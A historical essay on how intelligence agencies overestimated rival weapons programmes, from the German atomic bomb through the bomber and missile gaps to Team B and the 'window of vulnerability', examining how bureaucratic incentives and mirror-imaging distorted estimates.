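British intelligence had better evidence, described in Watson's popular account *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018). Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian scientist who spied for Britain, heard about the German decision at a gathering of physicists in Berlin in June 1942. In London R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence, noticed that German journals were suddenly printing fission research that dated from 1940 and 1941 but had been submitted only between February and April 1942. He inferred that Germany had kept the work secret while it hoped for a bomb and released it after giving up. The delay supported this inference more strongly than publication alone would have. During 1943, decoded German messages contained details of rockets, submarines and jet aircraft, but nothing about an atomic bomb.

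Peierls had followed where German physicists were and what they published, and had similarly concluded that Germany had no crash programme, though it was probably doing some atomic research.

Watson argues that Britain knew there would be no German bomb and kept this from the Americans until the end of 1943, by which time the American project had gone too far to stop. But "knew" is too strong, because the lack of any mention of a bomb programme in decoded German messages was weaker evidence than it looked. Germany had to test rockets in the open but could hide a uranium plant. Suppose an analyst initially thought a German programme was as likely as not, and judged that finding no mention of one was three times as likely if it did not exist as if it did. The probability of a programme would fall from 50 to 25 percent, which was still high enough to justify extensive precautions.

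Sharing the evidence also might not have stopped the American project. The Americans had read German journals themselves and suspected deception. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific director, saw a new German paper that suggested the Germans were far behind. He warned that their ignorance might be feigned.

### Alsos, and the decision to carry on

In September 1943 the army put General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build an American bomb, in charge of atomic intelligence as well. He organised the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German laboratories, documents and physicists. The team had not yet established how far the German programme had got when the Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944, and some American officers carried Geiger counters in case the Germans had spread radioactive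 material.

Big Think describes Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, reading captured papers in Strasbourg that November. The papers showed that the Germans were far from having a bomb. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had none and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. The Allies confirmed this in 1945, when they captured German scientists and laboratories.

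The Manhattan Project continued, but its purpose had been gradually changing from deterring Germany to attacking Japan, and some people had other aims. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, heard Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviet Union. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled that this felt like the betrayal of an ally.

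Rotblat had also begun to doubt that Germany could be ahead, since even the Americans were taking so long. The scientists of 1942 had assumed that Germany could do whatever they could, but Rotblat reasoned that Germany would find the hard parts at least as hard. Still, he could not rule out a shortcut, as he explained in a passage quoted in Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009). He stayed until he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up, then sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

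Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany. He thought the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

### The German physicists' opposite error

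After Germany's defeat the British held ten of its nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recorded their conversations. Bernstein and Cassidy, who published extracts with a commentary in *Bomb Apologetics*, report that the prisoners had thought they were far ahead of the Allies. On 6 August 1945, when news came that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima, Heisenberg at first thought the Americans were bluffing. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, told him that he and his colleagues were "just second-raters".

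That night Heisenberg admitted that he had never worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, then estimated about a ton. The American separation plants had produced about 70 kilograms by the middle of the month, enough for one bomb. Heisenberg's method was wrong, and he also made an arithmetic error, without which the method would have given 13 tons.

The physicists soon began to explain their failure as a moral choice. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that they could have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win. Bernstein and Cassidy reject this, because von Weizsäcker had offered the German army an idea for a bomb fuel in 1940. Bernstein and Cassidy think the physicists gave up because they judged a bomb unfeasible in wartime Germany, partly for sound economic reasons and partly because they overestimated the technical difficulties.

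Underestimating the Allies probably harmed the Germans little, since they could hardly have built a bomb in time anyway. It may have helped the Allies by removing one reason for Germany to race. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, notes that the main purpose of the project's secrecy was to hide it from Germany. Had German leaders known of it, they might have spent far more on their own bomb, and the Americans would then have helped to create the rival programme they feared.

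### What the American overestimate cost

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. It took 0.4 percent of American gross domestic product in 1944, and its workforce peaked at about 125,000. Popp and colleagues put the whole German nuclear budget at about 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, so the Americans spent roughly 500 times as much as the Germans.

A country that was winning the war could afford the money. The more serious consequence was that nuclear weapons existed sooner than they otherwise would have. No other country had a serious bomb programme during the war. The physics was widely known, so somebody would probably have built a bomb eventually, but perhaps years later. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, thinks the wartime effort may have brought the bomb forward by a decade. Nobody can test that figure, and someone who believes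 the bomb shortened the war with Japan would not count all its effects as harms.

The project also helped the Soviet Union, whose spies stole secrets from it. One of them was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had earlier helped Peierls assess German research for the British. American intelligence, which had overestimated Germany, expected no Soviet bomb test before 1953, but the first took place in August 1949. Houghton blames this error partly on the government's decision to dismantle Groves's intelligence organisation after the war. Analysts had almost no information from the Soviet Union, so they based many of their estimates on how long the work had taken in America and Germany.

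### Was it a mistaken sprint?

Belfield and Christian Ruhl used the German case in 2022 to warn about new technologies, including AI, in their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*. They called the Manhattan Project a mistaken "sprint", a crash effort to beat a rival who was not racing, and said the same of the American response to the supposed missile gap of the late 1950s. Hitler had no nuclear weapon for the American bomb to deter, and they argued that the Manhattan Project's main effect was to bring nuclear weapons into the world earlier. They thought better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the project.

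But they also accepted that the scientists, with the little they knew, were "surely right" to press for a bomb in 1942. A German monopoly on the bomb might have lost the Allies the war, so even a small chance of one justified spending 0.4 percent of national output. Waiting for proof was dangerous because an American bomb would take about three years to build.

Better intelligence would have helped only if it had also been continuous. Rosbaud learned of the German decision in early June 1942, and on 17 June Bush asked Roosevelt for permission to move from experiments to production. That week the Americans could have learned from a report from Berlin that Germany had stopped, but not that it would never start again. If they had been confident of noticing a restart, they could have kept their research and pilot plants going as a hedge and enlarged them when necessary, because German factories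 would also have taken years to build. They lacked that confidence, and did not put anyone in charge of all atomic intelligence until fifteen months later.

The argument for starting the bomb programme does not justify continuing it after November 1944, because by then the Americans knew that Germany had no bomb. They had also built much of what they needed, including the first large plutonium reactor, which started up that September. Stopping would therefore have recovered little of the money, but it could still have delayed the arrival of nuclear weapons and left Soviet spies with less to steal. A government could have decided to finish the bomb for use against Japan, but that was a new reason and needed a separate decision. Rotblat might have raised the question, but the security officers at Los Alamos forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

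## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1955–1961: how organisations inflate an estimate

In the 1950s American intelligence agencies twice predicted that the Soviet Union would soon overtake the United States in long-range nuclear weapons. Between 1955 and 1957 they projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers. According to Garthoff, the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers. In December 1957 they projected up to 500 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, when there were four. The scientists who overestimated Germany in 1942 had hardly any intelligence organisation behind them, but the estimates of the 1950s came from permanent agencies, several of them part of armed services that wanted to buy bombers and missiles of their own.

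### Counting bombers at an air show

On 13 July 1955, American air attachés in Moscow watched 28 Bison bombers, a new type thought able to reach the United States, fly past. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many as it displayed. In his chapter of Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection about the episode, Fred Kaplan explains how analysts turned this into a forecast. They worked out the floor space of the only Bison factory from German wartime photographs and assumed that it ran two shifts. They applied an American rule for how quickly aircraft production speeds up with practice, then added a second factory that did not yet exist. They arrived at about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. The forecast looked right because American targeting studies had separately concluded that a Soviet attack would need about 500.

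The Air Force assumed that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten. Edward Proctor, who ran economic analysis at the CIA, tested this against the tail numbers in the attachés' photographs. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, and never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Proctor's analysts concluded that the batches were of five, which halved the estimated output. The Air Force replied that the analysts had seen too few aircraft to be sure. The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, photographed the aircraft factories, and by 1958 the agencies had dropped the large bomber projections. Some analysts later wondered whether the same planes had flown past the crowd twice in 1955, but nobody has confirmed it.

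### From 500 bombers to 500 missiles

Until March 1957 the agencies expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM that August and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. American intelligence had missed both (David 2020, *Starting to Crack a Hard Target*). The agencies moved the date forward to 1958 or 1959 and projected up to 500 missiles. Kaplan thinks they took the number from the bomber forecast. Analysts had already decided that the Soviet Union wanted a force able to destroy American nuclear bases, and when the bombers failed to appear they assumed it had chosen missiles instead.

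Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact that June. He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power, according to Thielmann's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* (Arms Control Association).

The best evidence against a large Soviet missile force was the small number of tests. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had counted six ICBM launches. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told CIA director Allen Dulles that there must have been more, because in Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready. The low count did conflict with the forecast, but that could also mean the forecast was too high. Dulles's staff slowly accepted this explanation. In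 August 1959 a panel of outside experts, which had expected 30 to 40 tests by then, learned that there had been 25 and concluded that the Soviet programme was not a crash effort.

Soviet ICBM testing stopped for a long period in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, Army and Navy took this to mean that the missile had problems, while the Air Force thought it had none and that the Soviet Union was already deploying it.

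### Proving that the missiles were not there

The U-2 had helped settle the argument about bombers because analysts knew where the factories were. To show that the Soviet Union had few missiles, they had to look everywhere it might have put them. President Eisenhower also stopped the flights for sixteen months, partly because of Soviet protests. By April 1960 a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. On 1 May a U-2 set out to photograph several of the most likely places. Soviet forces shot it down, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended.

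Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, argued that the Soviet Union was hiding its ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. If they were right, a site could hold missiles even when photographs of it showed none.

In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By the summer, satellite photographs showed that many of the suspected sites had no missiles or were at an early stage of construction. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers. The first Soviet ICBM was enormous, and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long, so Soviet leaders had deployed only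 a handful while they waited for a better model.

### What each agency stood to gain

The agencies disagreed most in the last year before the correction. CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, whose study Bird and Bird reprint, give each agency's projection of Soviet ICBM launchers for mid-1963, when the actual number was 91.

| Agency | Projection made in August 1960 | Projection made in June 1961 | Interest in the result |
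|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 700 | 550 | Wanted large bomber and missile forces |
| State Department | Between 400 and 700 | 200–450 | Had no weapons to buy |
| CIA | 400 | 150–300 | Had no weapons to buy, but wanted a larger role in military intelligence |
| Army and Navy | 200 | 100–200 | Competed with the Air Force for money |

In June 1961 the Air Force also forecast 1,450 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1966. The Soviet Union reached that number in 1971.

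The order of the estimates fits the budget motive. A high estimate of Soviet missiles gave the Air Force a reason to buy its own and a long list of targets for them, and Kaplan says its intelligence officers were under constant pressure to support its budget. Early in 1960, Air Force intelligence also briefed the heads of the other agencies on its list of suspected launch sites but withheld the data from the joint committee on missiles. The committee's chairman, himself an Air Force colonel, had to request it formally.

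But the budget motive doesn't explain the whole table. The State Department had no weapons to buy, yet its estimate ranked second. In August 1960 the CIA's figure was more than four times too high. The budget motive doesn't clearly explain the Navy's low estimate either, because a large Soviet missile force would have strengthened the case for its new Polaris submarines, which could survive an attack that destroyed air bases. The Navy may have been nearly right for a bad reason. Its head of intelligence, Keith Brewer, had worked on the American bomb and could not believe that any other country could repeat the work. For years he doubted that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb.

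A 1960 review of Soviet manpower makes the budget motive more plausible, because the Army and Navy also estimated too high. In January Khrushchev announced that he would cut his armed forces, which he put at 3,624,000, by a third. The latest American estimate was 4,325,000, and Dulles ordered a new study. Each American service reported on its own Soviet counterpart, and the combined total was higher than before. CIA analysts then asked the services to justify their numbers in detail, and in many cases the services could not. In May all the agencies agreed that Khrushchev's figure was "substantially correct".

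Garthoff also gives innocent reasons for the error. The Navy had been counting ships and the Air Force aircraft, and neither had paid much attention to the number of men. The Army knew roughly how many Soviet divisions there were but assumed that on average they had 70 percent of their full strength, when they had about half that. In the early 1950s, the same agencies had made the opposite mistake, estimating 4 to 4.5 million men when the real number had risen to nearly 6 million. Services trying to inflate the threat would have been unlikely to undercount Soviet soldiers by more than a million.

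### Blame, requirements and elections

Fear of blame could affect every agency, including those with no weapons to buy. As Thielmann observes, an organisation that warns of every possible calamity can say it was right when one of them happens. An official who lowered an estimate, however, could have to defend the change. In January 1960, after the agencies had reduced their projections, Dulles appeared before two Senate committees under Lyndon Johnson, who asked him why the "yardstick" for measuring the threat had changed. A year earlier the defence secretary had testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor had now told Congress that there was no gap, because the new estimates covered what the Soviet Union would probably do rather than what it could do. Dulles defended a projection of 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, which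 was still at least 35 times too high.

The hearing shows that officials had reason to fear lowering an estimate, but not how much this fear affected the numbers, because the agencies did not state their safety margins separately. The insurance argument would also have led the agencies to estimate higher.

Analysts also estimated what the Soviet Union would build by asking what it "required", and they answered as American planners would have. The historian Kyle Balzer calls this mirror-imaging in The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy*. The United States relied on intercontinental bombers, so analysts expected the Soviet Union to build a fleet of them too. In 1954 they forecast that it would have as many as 850 tankers by 1959 to refuel its bombers in the air. The Soviet air force had no experience of aerial refuelling at the time, and it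 acquired only about 70 tankers.

Mirror-imaging has the best support of these explanations because it also accounts for estimates that were too low. In 1960 the agencies thought the Soviet Union required 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not America. It eventually deployed 709. The agencies had also expected about 700 Soviet medium bombers, and by 1960 there were more than twice as many. Soviet leaders worried about NATO forces and American nuclear bases near their borders, a concern that American analysts considered secondary. An agency that simply exaggerated everything would have overestimated these weapons too. British analysts estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately from much the same raw evidence, so the evidence alone did not make the American error inevitable.

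Politicians spread the highest numbers. Lanphier took his complaint about missile tests to Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary with presidential ambitions, who repeated it to Dulles and Eisenhower. John F. Kennedy said during the 1960 campaign that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Eisenhower doubted it, partly because of the earlier bomber gap, which he had asked an aide to look into, but he would not reveal the secret U-2 evidence to his critics. The campaign made the public more afraid, but it does not explain the estimates well, because the agencies produced their highest projections in 1957 and had begun to lower them by early 1960.

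Even careful outsiders could be misled. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, tested their conclusions against Soviet forces of 150 or 250 missiles. They thought these numbers were cautious because the only estimates they had seen predicted 500. They didn't know that the Army and Navy expected about 50 by mid-1961.

### Was it honest uncertainty?

The CIA's own explanation was simpler. Howard Stoertz's 1968 review for the agency, included in CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), blamed a lack of evidence and of American experience with missiles. The documents support much of this. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who oversaw the national estimates, drafted a note for the CIA director to use with Congress. He wrote that the evidence on Soviet missile production and deployment was so fragmentary that the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers.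 They gave numbers anyway because the ICBM was too important to leave out.

If the agencies were that uncertain, they should have given much wider ranges. The projection that Dulles defended in 1960 ran from 140 to 200 launchers, and the true number was four. A range that reflected the uncertainty would have started close to zero. Herbert Lin's *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace* suggests why analysts so often understate their doubts: policymakers tend to find an estimate useless if it admits great uncertainty. The lack of evidence left room for a large error, and assumptions about Soviet requirements pushed the estimate too high. Budgets best explain why the Air Force's estimates stayed so far above the other agencies'. It dissented from the lower estimate even in September 1961, when the satellite photographs were available.

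### How many Minutemen?

The main American response was the Minuteman, an ICBM kept in an underground silo. In March 1961 Kennedy added three squadrons of 50 missiles each, partly in place of a mobile version that he postponed, according to *Missile Hearings 16 MAY 1961* (1961). The agencies had not yet corrected their estimates. By November the government had ordered 600 Minutemen.

*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, written in September 1961, put current Soviet strength at 25 to 50 launchers, so McNamara knew there was no missile gap. He still recommended having 900 Minuteman missiles in silos and 100 mobile ones by mid-1967. The Air Force wanted 2,300 in silos and 300 mobile. Together, the services' requests for long-range nuclear forces would have cost about $10 billion more over five years than his own $31.3 billion plan.

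McNamara justified his recommendation of a thousand missiles with a list of 1,350 to 2,200 Soviet targets expected in 1967. Between 400 and 1,100 of these were missile silos, although he had no evidence that the Soviet Union was building any. He also described a hedge that might have allowed a smaller force. The United States was expanding its factories to make more than 60 Minutemen a month, and could have new ones in their silos in about 26 months. He was confident of detecting a larger Soviet build-up in time to respond, and satellites had made that confidence reasonable.

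*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* reports that most of Kennedy's advisers thought the planned forces were larger than they could justify on purely military grounds, particularly given the latest intelligence. They wondered whether the plan would provoke the Soviet Union into building more, but found this hard to judge. They also warned that much of the public believed national security required ever more missiles, so even a slower build-up would be difficult to defend.

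An official's comment on the 1963 plan, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, suggested that McNamara might have set the number of missiles for political reasons, choosing the smallest force the services would accept. McNamara had changed his main argument each year. In 1961 he wanted to be able to strike Soviet forces, in 1962 to limit damage to the United States, and in 1963 to be certain of destroying Soviet society. The planned total of American missiles hardly changed, while the estimated number of urgent Soviet targets fell from 1,225 to 750. McNamara's case for 1,200 Minutemen instead of 950 also stacked margins, because it depended on six pessimistic assumptions all coming true. Even if each had a 50% chance, the chance of all six was 1 in 64.

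The extra 250 missiles would have cost about a billion dollars over five years. Gordon, the budget director, estimated in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (1963) that they would raise Soviet deaths in a war under expected conditions from 158 million to 164 million. The government eventually settled on 1,000 Minutemen, the level recorded in *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*.

In 1961 McNamara priced a hundred silo-based Minutemen at $461 million. At that rate, a thousand would have cost about $4.6 billion, excluding development and operating costs. The overestimate was responsible for only part of this spending, because the United States would have built some ICBMs anyway and the government approved about 400 of the thousand after learning that the gap did not exist. But by then the estimates had helped create the orders, the Air Force's expectations and the public alarm that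 made a smaller number hard to choose.

Lyndon Johnson, who had questioned Dulles sharply in 1960, was president by 1967. In a remark that Lin quotes, he said satellite photography alone was worth ten times the $35 to $40 billion the country had spent on space. He said the photographs had shown that earlier guesses about enemy missiles were "way off", and added, "We were building things that we didn't need to build."

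### Did the build-up lead to Cuba?

In December 1960 Air Force intelligence warned that the Soviet Union might use its advantage within 24 months to make the United States choose between war and backing down. A crisis came in October 1962, after the Soviet Union secretly placed nuclear missiles in Cuba. But Garthoff attributes the crisis to Soviet weakness, and the Soviet Union backed down. In mid-1962 it had 38 ICBM launchers, while American plans called for 222 ICBMs and submarine missiles by then. It also had hundreds of shorter-range missiles, which could reach the United States if based in Cuba.

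The American overestimate may have contributed to Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba in two ways. It helped to start a build-up that, under McNamara's plan, would give the United States more than 1,100 ICBMs and submarine missiles by mid-1964. Then, when the columnist Joseph Alsop published the corrected, lower estimate in September 1961, Khrushchev lost the political benefit of missiles he did not have. Putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba was a quick substitute for ICBMs.

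Historians disagree about how much this mattered to Khrushchev. Some think he mainly wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, since the United States had backed a failed landing there in April 1961. Others emphasise the nuclear balance or his attempt to force the Western powers out of Berlin, and he may have had all these aims. The Minuteman programme cannot have caused the Soviet inferiority of 1962, because McNamara's plan had no Minuteman missiles in service before the second half of that year. The Soviet Union was behind mainly because it had chosen to wait for a better missile. The American build-up could still have influenced Khrushchev by making him unlikely to catch up soon, even with the better missile.

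## American estimates of Soviet missiles after 1961: too low, then too high

After satellites disproved the missile gap in 1961, the American agencies lowered their forecasts of Soviet missiles, and by 1963 they had lowered them too far. For most of the 1960s they expected far fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union went on to build. In the late 1970s they overestimated how accurate those missiles were and how many warheads they would carry. Garthoff thinks the low forecasts contributed to the later alarm.

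### A "satisfactory deterrent"

Satellites let the agencies count finished launchers and those under construction, so their forecasts for the next year or two were usually close. Their longer-range forecasts were much worse, as Garthoff shows by comparing them with later counts.

| Date of estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
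| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Even Air Force intelligence, which had produced the highest forecasts during the missile gap, expected only 600 to 900 by mid-1970.

In the 1963 estimate, reproduced in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), analysts saw no sign that the Soviet Union wanted to match the United States in numbers or to be able to destroy the American forces in a single blow. It had accepted being weaker for years. It also had to pay for missile defences and a space programme, and Khrushchev wanted more money for the civilian economy. They judged that a force of 400 launchers, with the newer ones in hardened silos, would be enough to deter an attack. The upper figure of 700 allowed for the possibility that Soviet leaders also wanted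 to be able to strike first if war seemed unavoidable. By 1965 the agencies said outright that the Soviet Union wanted only "a satisfactory deterrent".

The 1964 estimate added that Soviet leaders would not try to catch up, because the United States would notice and build more. *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) points out that analysts expected the prospect of an arms race to restrain the Soviet Union. Khrushchev lost power six days after the agencies issued that estimate, and the number of Soviet missiles rose quickly under his successors.

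Garthoff finds the agencies' reasoning hard to understand. The United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack, and it had decided that this took more than 1,000 ICBMs. Soviet leaders might have wanted spare missiles for the same reason, or equal numbers as a mark of equal status. Analysts in the 1950s had wrongly assumed that Soviet planners thought like Americans, but on this point the assumption would have helped them.

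The agencies raised their forecasts every year from 1965 but did not accept until 1969 that the Soviet Union wanted at least rough equality with the United States. In 1970 they projected three possible Soviet forces, ranging from 1,350 to 2,100 launchers. Garthoff calls this range too broad to be of much use, but it did contain the right answer, unlike the narrow range Dulles had defended in 1960.

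### What the low forecasts cost

The low forecasts did little direct military harm, partly because the earlier overestimate, known as the missile gap, had helped persuade the United States to order 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It also had 54 older Titan missiles, as well as bombers and missile submarines.

The United States stopped adding missiles and bombers in 1967, after adding 1,060 in five years. The Soviet Union then added 1,050 in the five years from 1968, passing the American total in 1973. But in 1970 the United States began fitting its missiles with several warheads each. In 1980 it still had 9,200 long-range nuclear warheads and bombs, compared with the Soviet Union's 6,000.

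Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence under President Reagan, thought American restraint had done more harm than this suggests. He told Trachtenberg and colleagues that by stopping at 1,000 Minuteman silos, McNamara had given Soviet planners a fixed number of targets to design their forces against. If he was right, better forecasts might have led to a larger or less exposed American force. How much that mattered depends on whether Soviet missiles could destroy the silos.

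The low forecasts also damaged trust in the agencies. The agencies had been wrong in the same direction for six years, largely because they thought Soviet aims were modest, so critics had good reason to doubt them when they again described Soviet aims as limited in the 1970s. According to Garthoff, the low forecasts made the growing Soviet force more alarming, which affected later estimates of the danger to Minuteman.

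### Team B

In the mid-1970s several members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, complained that the estimates of 1974 and 1975 were too complacent. They proposed giving a group of outsiders the same secret evidence the official analysts had and asking it to write a competing estimate. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. The group, known as Team B, worked that summer and autumn under the historian Richard Pipes, while the agencies wrote their own estimate. Two smaller panels studied missile accuracy and air defence.

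A second team can be a good way to test an estimate, but this one could correct only an estimate that was too low. The organisers chose people who already thought the threat was greater than the agencies did, and nobody set up a team to argue that it was smaller.

Team B concluded that within ten years Soviet leaders might expect to have enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. It rejected the idea that a weak economy might slow the Soviet build-up. It forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was 235. It also forecast a mobile missile defence, which never appeared. American intelligence had found no Soviet work on detecting submarines by means other than sound, and Team B considered this absence ominous. American scientists had treated missing evidence about the German atomic bomb in much the same way.

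Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of their military spending, and they did not speed it up again for nine years. The CIA missed this too. It estimated growth at 4 to 5 percent a year until 1982, when its analysts found that the true rate since 1976 had been about 2 percent and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown.

Garthoff thinks Team B had little direct effect on the estimates. Its conclusions soon leaked to the press, encouraged the military agencies in their dissents and made the CIA more guarded about Soviet aims. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, thinks Team B had more influence. He says that after 1976 the agencies generally raised their estimates of the new Soviet missiles' accuracy somewhat, and came to describe the Soviet goal as the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. But in both accounts, the larger change in the accuracy estimates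 followed Soviet flight tests that began in late 1977, which analysts believed were more successful than they were.

### The window of vulnerability

These tests mattered because the Soviet Union had begun to deploy missiles with multiple independently targeted reentry vehicles (MIRVs). A MIRVed missile can aim each of its warheads at a different target, so one missile can threaten several silos if the warheads are accurate enough. By the late 1970s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs with only 210 of its own 1,400 ICBMs.

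If a Soviet attack had destroyed the American ICBMs, the president would still have had submarines and bombers, which could have destroyed more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy by value. But those who feared such an attack argued that only the ICBMs could hit Soviet missile silos. Without them, a president could retaliate against Soviet cities, but the Soviet Union would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return. The president might therefore do nothing, and Soviet leaders who expected this might become bolder in a crisis. The "window of vulnerability" ran from the early 1980s until new American missiles arrived in the middle or late part of the decade.

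The argument depended heavily on accuracy. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable, the radius within which half the warheads land. If that radius is *c*, the chance that a warhead lands within a distance *r* of its target is 1 − 0.5^*n*, where *n* = (*r*/*c*)².

A half-megaton warhead must land within about 320 metres to destroy a silo as strong as Podvig assumes. He also assumes that 85 percent of warheads work. If *c* is 250 metres, in the middle of the American estimates, one warhead has a 58 percent chance of destroying its silo, and two have an 82 percent chance. If *c* is 375 metres, the chances fall to 34 and 56 percent. With two warheads aimed at each silo, 180 of 1,000 Minutemen would survive in the first case and 440 in the second.

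The second case is closer to what the Soviet Union could do. Podvig checked the American figures against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee.

| Measure | American estimate | Podvig, from Soviet documents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first MIRVed missiles | 470 metres, later 400 | 650–700 metres |
| Accuracy of the improved versions, in service from 1979 | 220–280 metres | 350–400 metres |
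| Blast pressure that Soviet silos could withstand | 5,000 pounds per square inch, or even 15,000–25,000 | 1,500 at most, and 150 or less for four silos in ten |
| Soviet ICBMs left after an American first strike, late 1970s | About 650 | About 300 |
| Share of Minuteman silos that two warheads each would destroy | 75–80 percent in the early 1980s | Not that high until about 1991 |

Podvig had to convert the Soviet accuracy figures from a different measure. The test flights covered only 6,300 kilometres, while a missile aimed at an American silo would have had to fly 8,000 or more, so it would probably have been less accurate in war. In the early 1980s the Soviet force also still included many older, less accurate missiles, which the simple calculation above leaves out.

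The documents show a much clearer swing from low to high in the forecasts of missile numbers than in the estimates of accuracy. Garthoff writes that the agencies tended to underestimate Soviet accuracy in the early 1970s and perhaps overcompensated later. But even the cautious estimate of 470 metres for the first Soviet MIRVed missiles overstated their accuracy.

By the early 1980s those forecasts had become too high because analysts combined separate forecasts for each weapon. From 1978 to 1985 even the lowest forecast of Soviet warheads was above the true number. In 1982 CIA analysts realised that each weapon's forecast looked reasonable, but that the Soviet Union could not have bought all the weapons without a huge increase in spending. They could not work out which ones to cut, so the total stayed too high. In 1986 the head of the CIA's Soviet office proposed a footnote explaining the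 problem, but the final estimate did not include it.

The fear of a window of vulnerability supported three large American programmes: the MX, a ten-warhead ICBM; the Trident II, a more accurate submarine missile; and the Strategic Defense Initiative, begun in 1983 to develop defences against missiles. The fear did not create all of them. Ronald Zwart, writing shortly before the first MX entered service, traced that missile's origins to the early 1970s, before Team B met. The MX was meant to survive an attack and then quickly destroy hardened Soviet targets.

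In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft effectively dismissed the "window of vulnerability". It still used the inflated estimates, but concluded that the Soviet Union could not disarm the United States because bombers and submarines would survive. American intelligence agencies had made the same point in an estimate ten years earlier. The commission recommended putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos, which had supposedly become too vulnerable. Soon afterwards, the agencies reduced their figures for Soviet missile accuracy, and in their next estimate they moved the date at which Minuteman would become vulnerable to the early 1990s. The United States deployed only 50 MX missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, and withdrew the last in 2005.

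By Podvig's figures, Soviet silos were more vulnerable than American ones. Of 1,398 Soviet ICBMs in 1979, only about 300 would have been available to retaliate after an American first strike, and that number fell as the United States introduced more accurate missiles with more powerful warheads.

### The MIRV and the defences it was meant to beat

The United States had introduced the MIRV partly because of an earlier overestimate. In the 1960s the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, which Americans called Galosh. It was also deploying a new long-range anti-aircraft missile, the SA-5, as part of what Americans called the Tallinn system. The SA-5 worked at high altitude, but American bomber crews planned to fly in low, so some analysts, especially in the Air Force and the Defense Department, suspected that its real purpose was to shoot down missiles.

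In the late 1960s, the American National Intelligence Estimates wrongly described a possible Soviet missile defence with as many as 7,000 launchers. Garthoff explains that the Soviet Union was preparing its air defences against all the hostile air forces around its borders, not only American long-range bombers.

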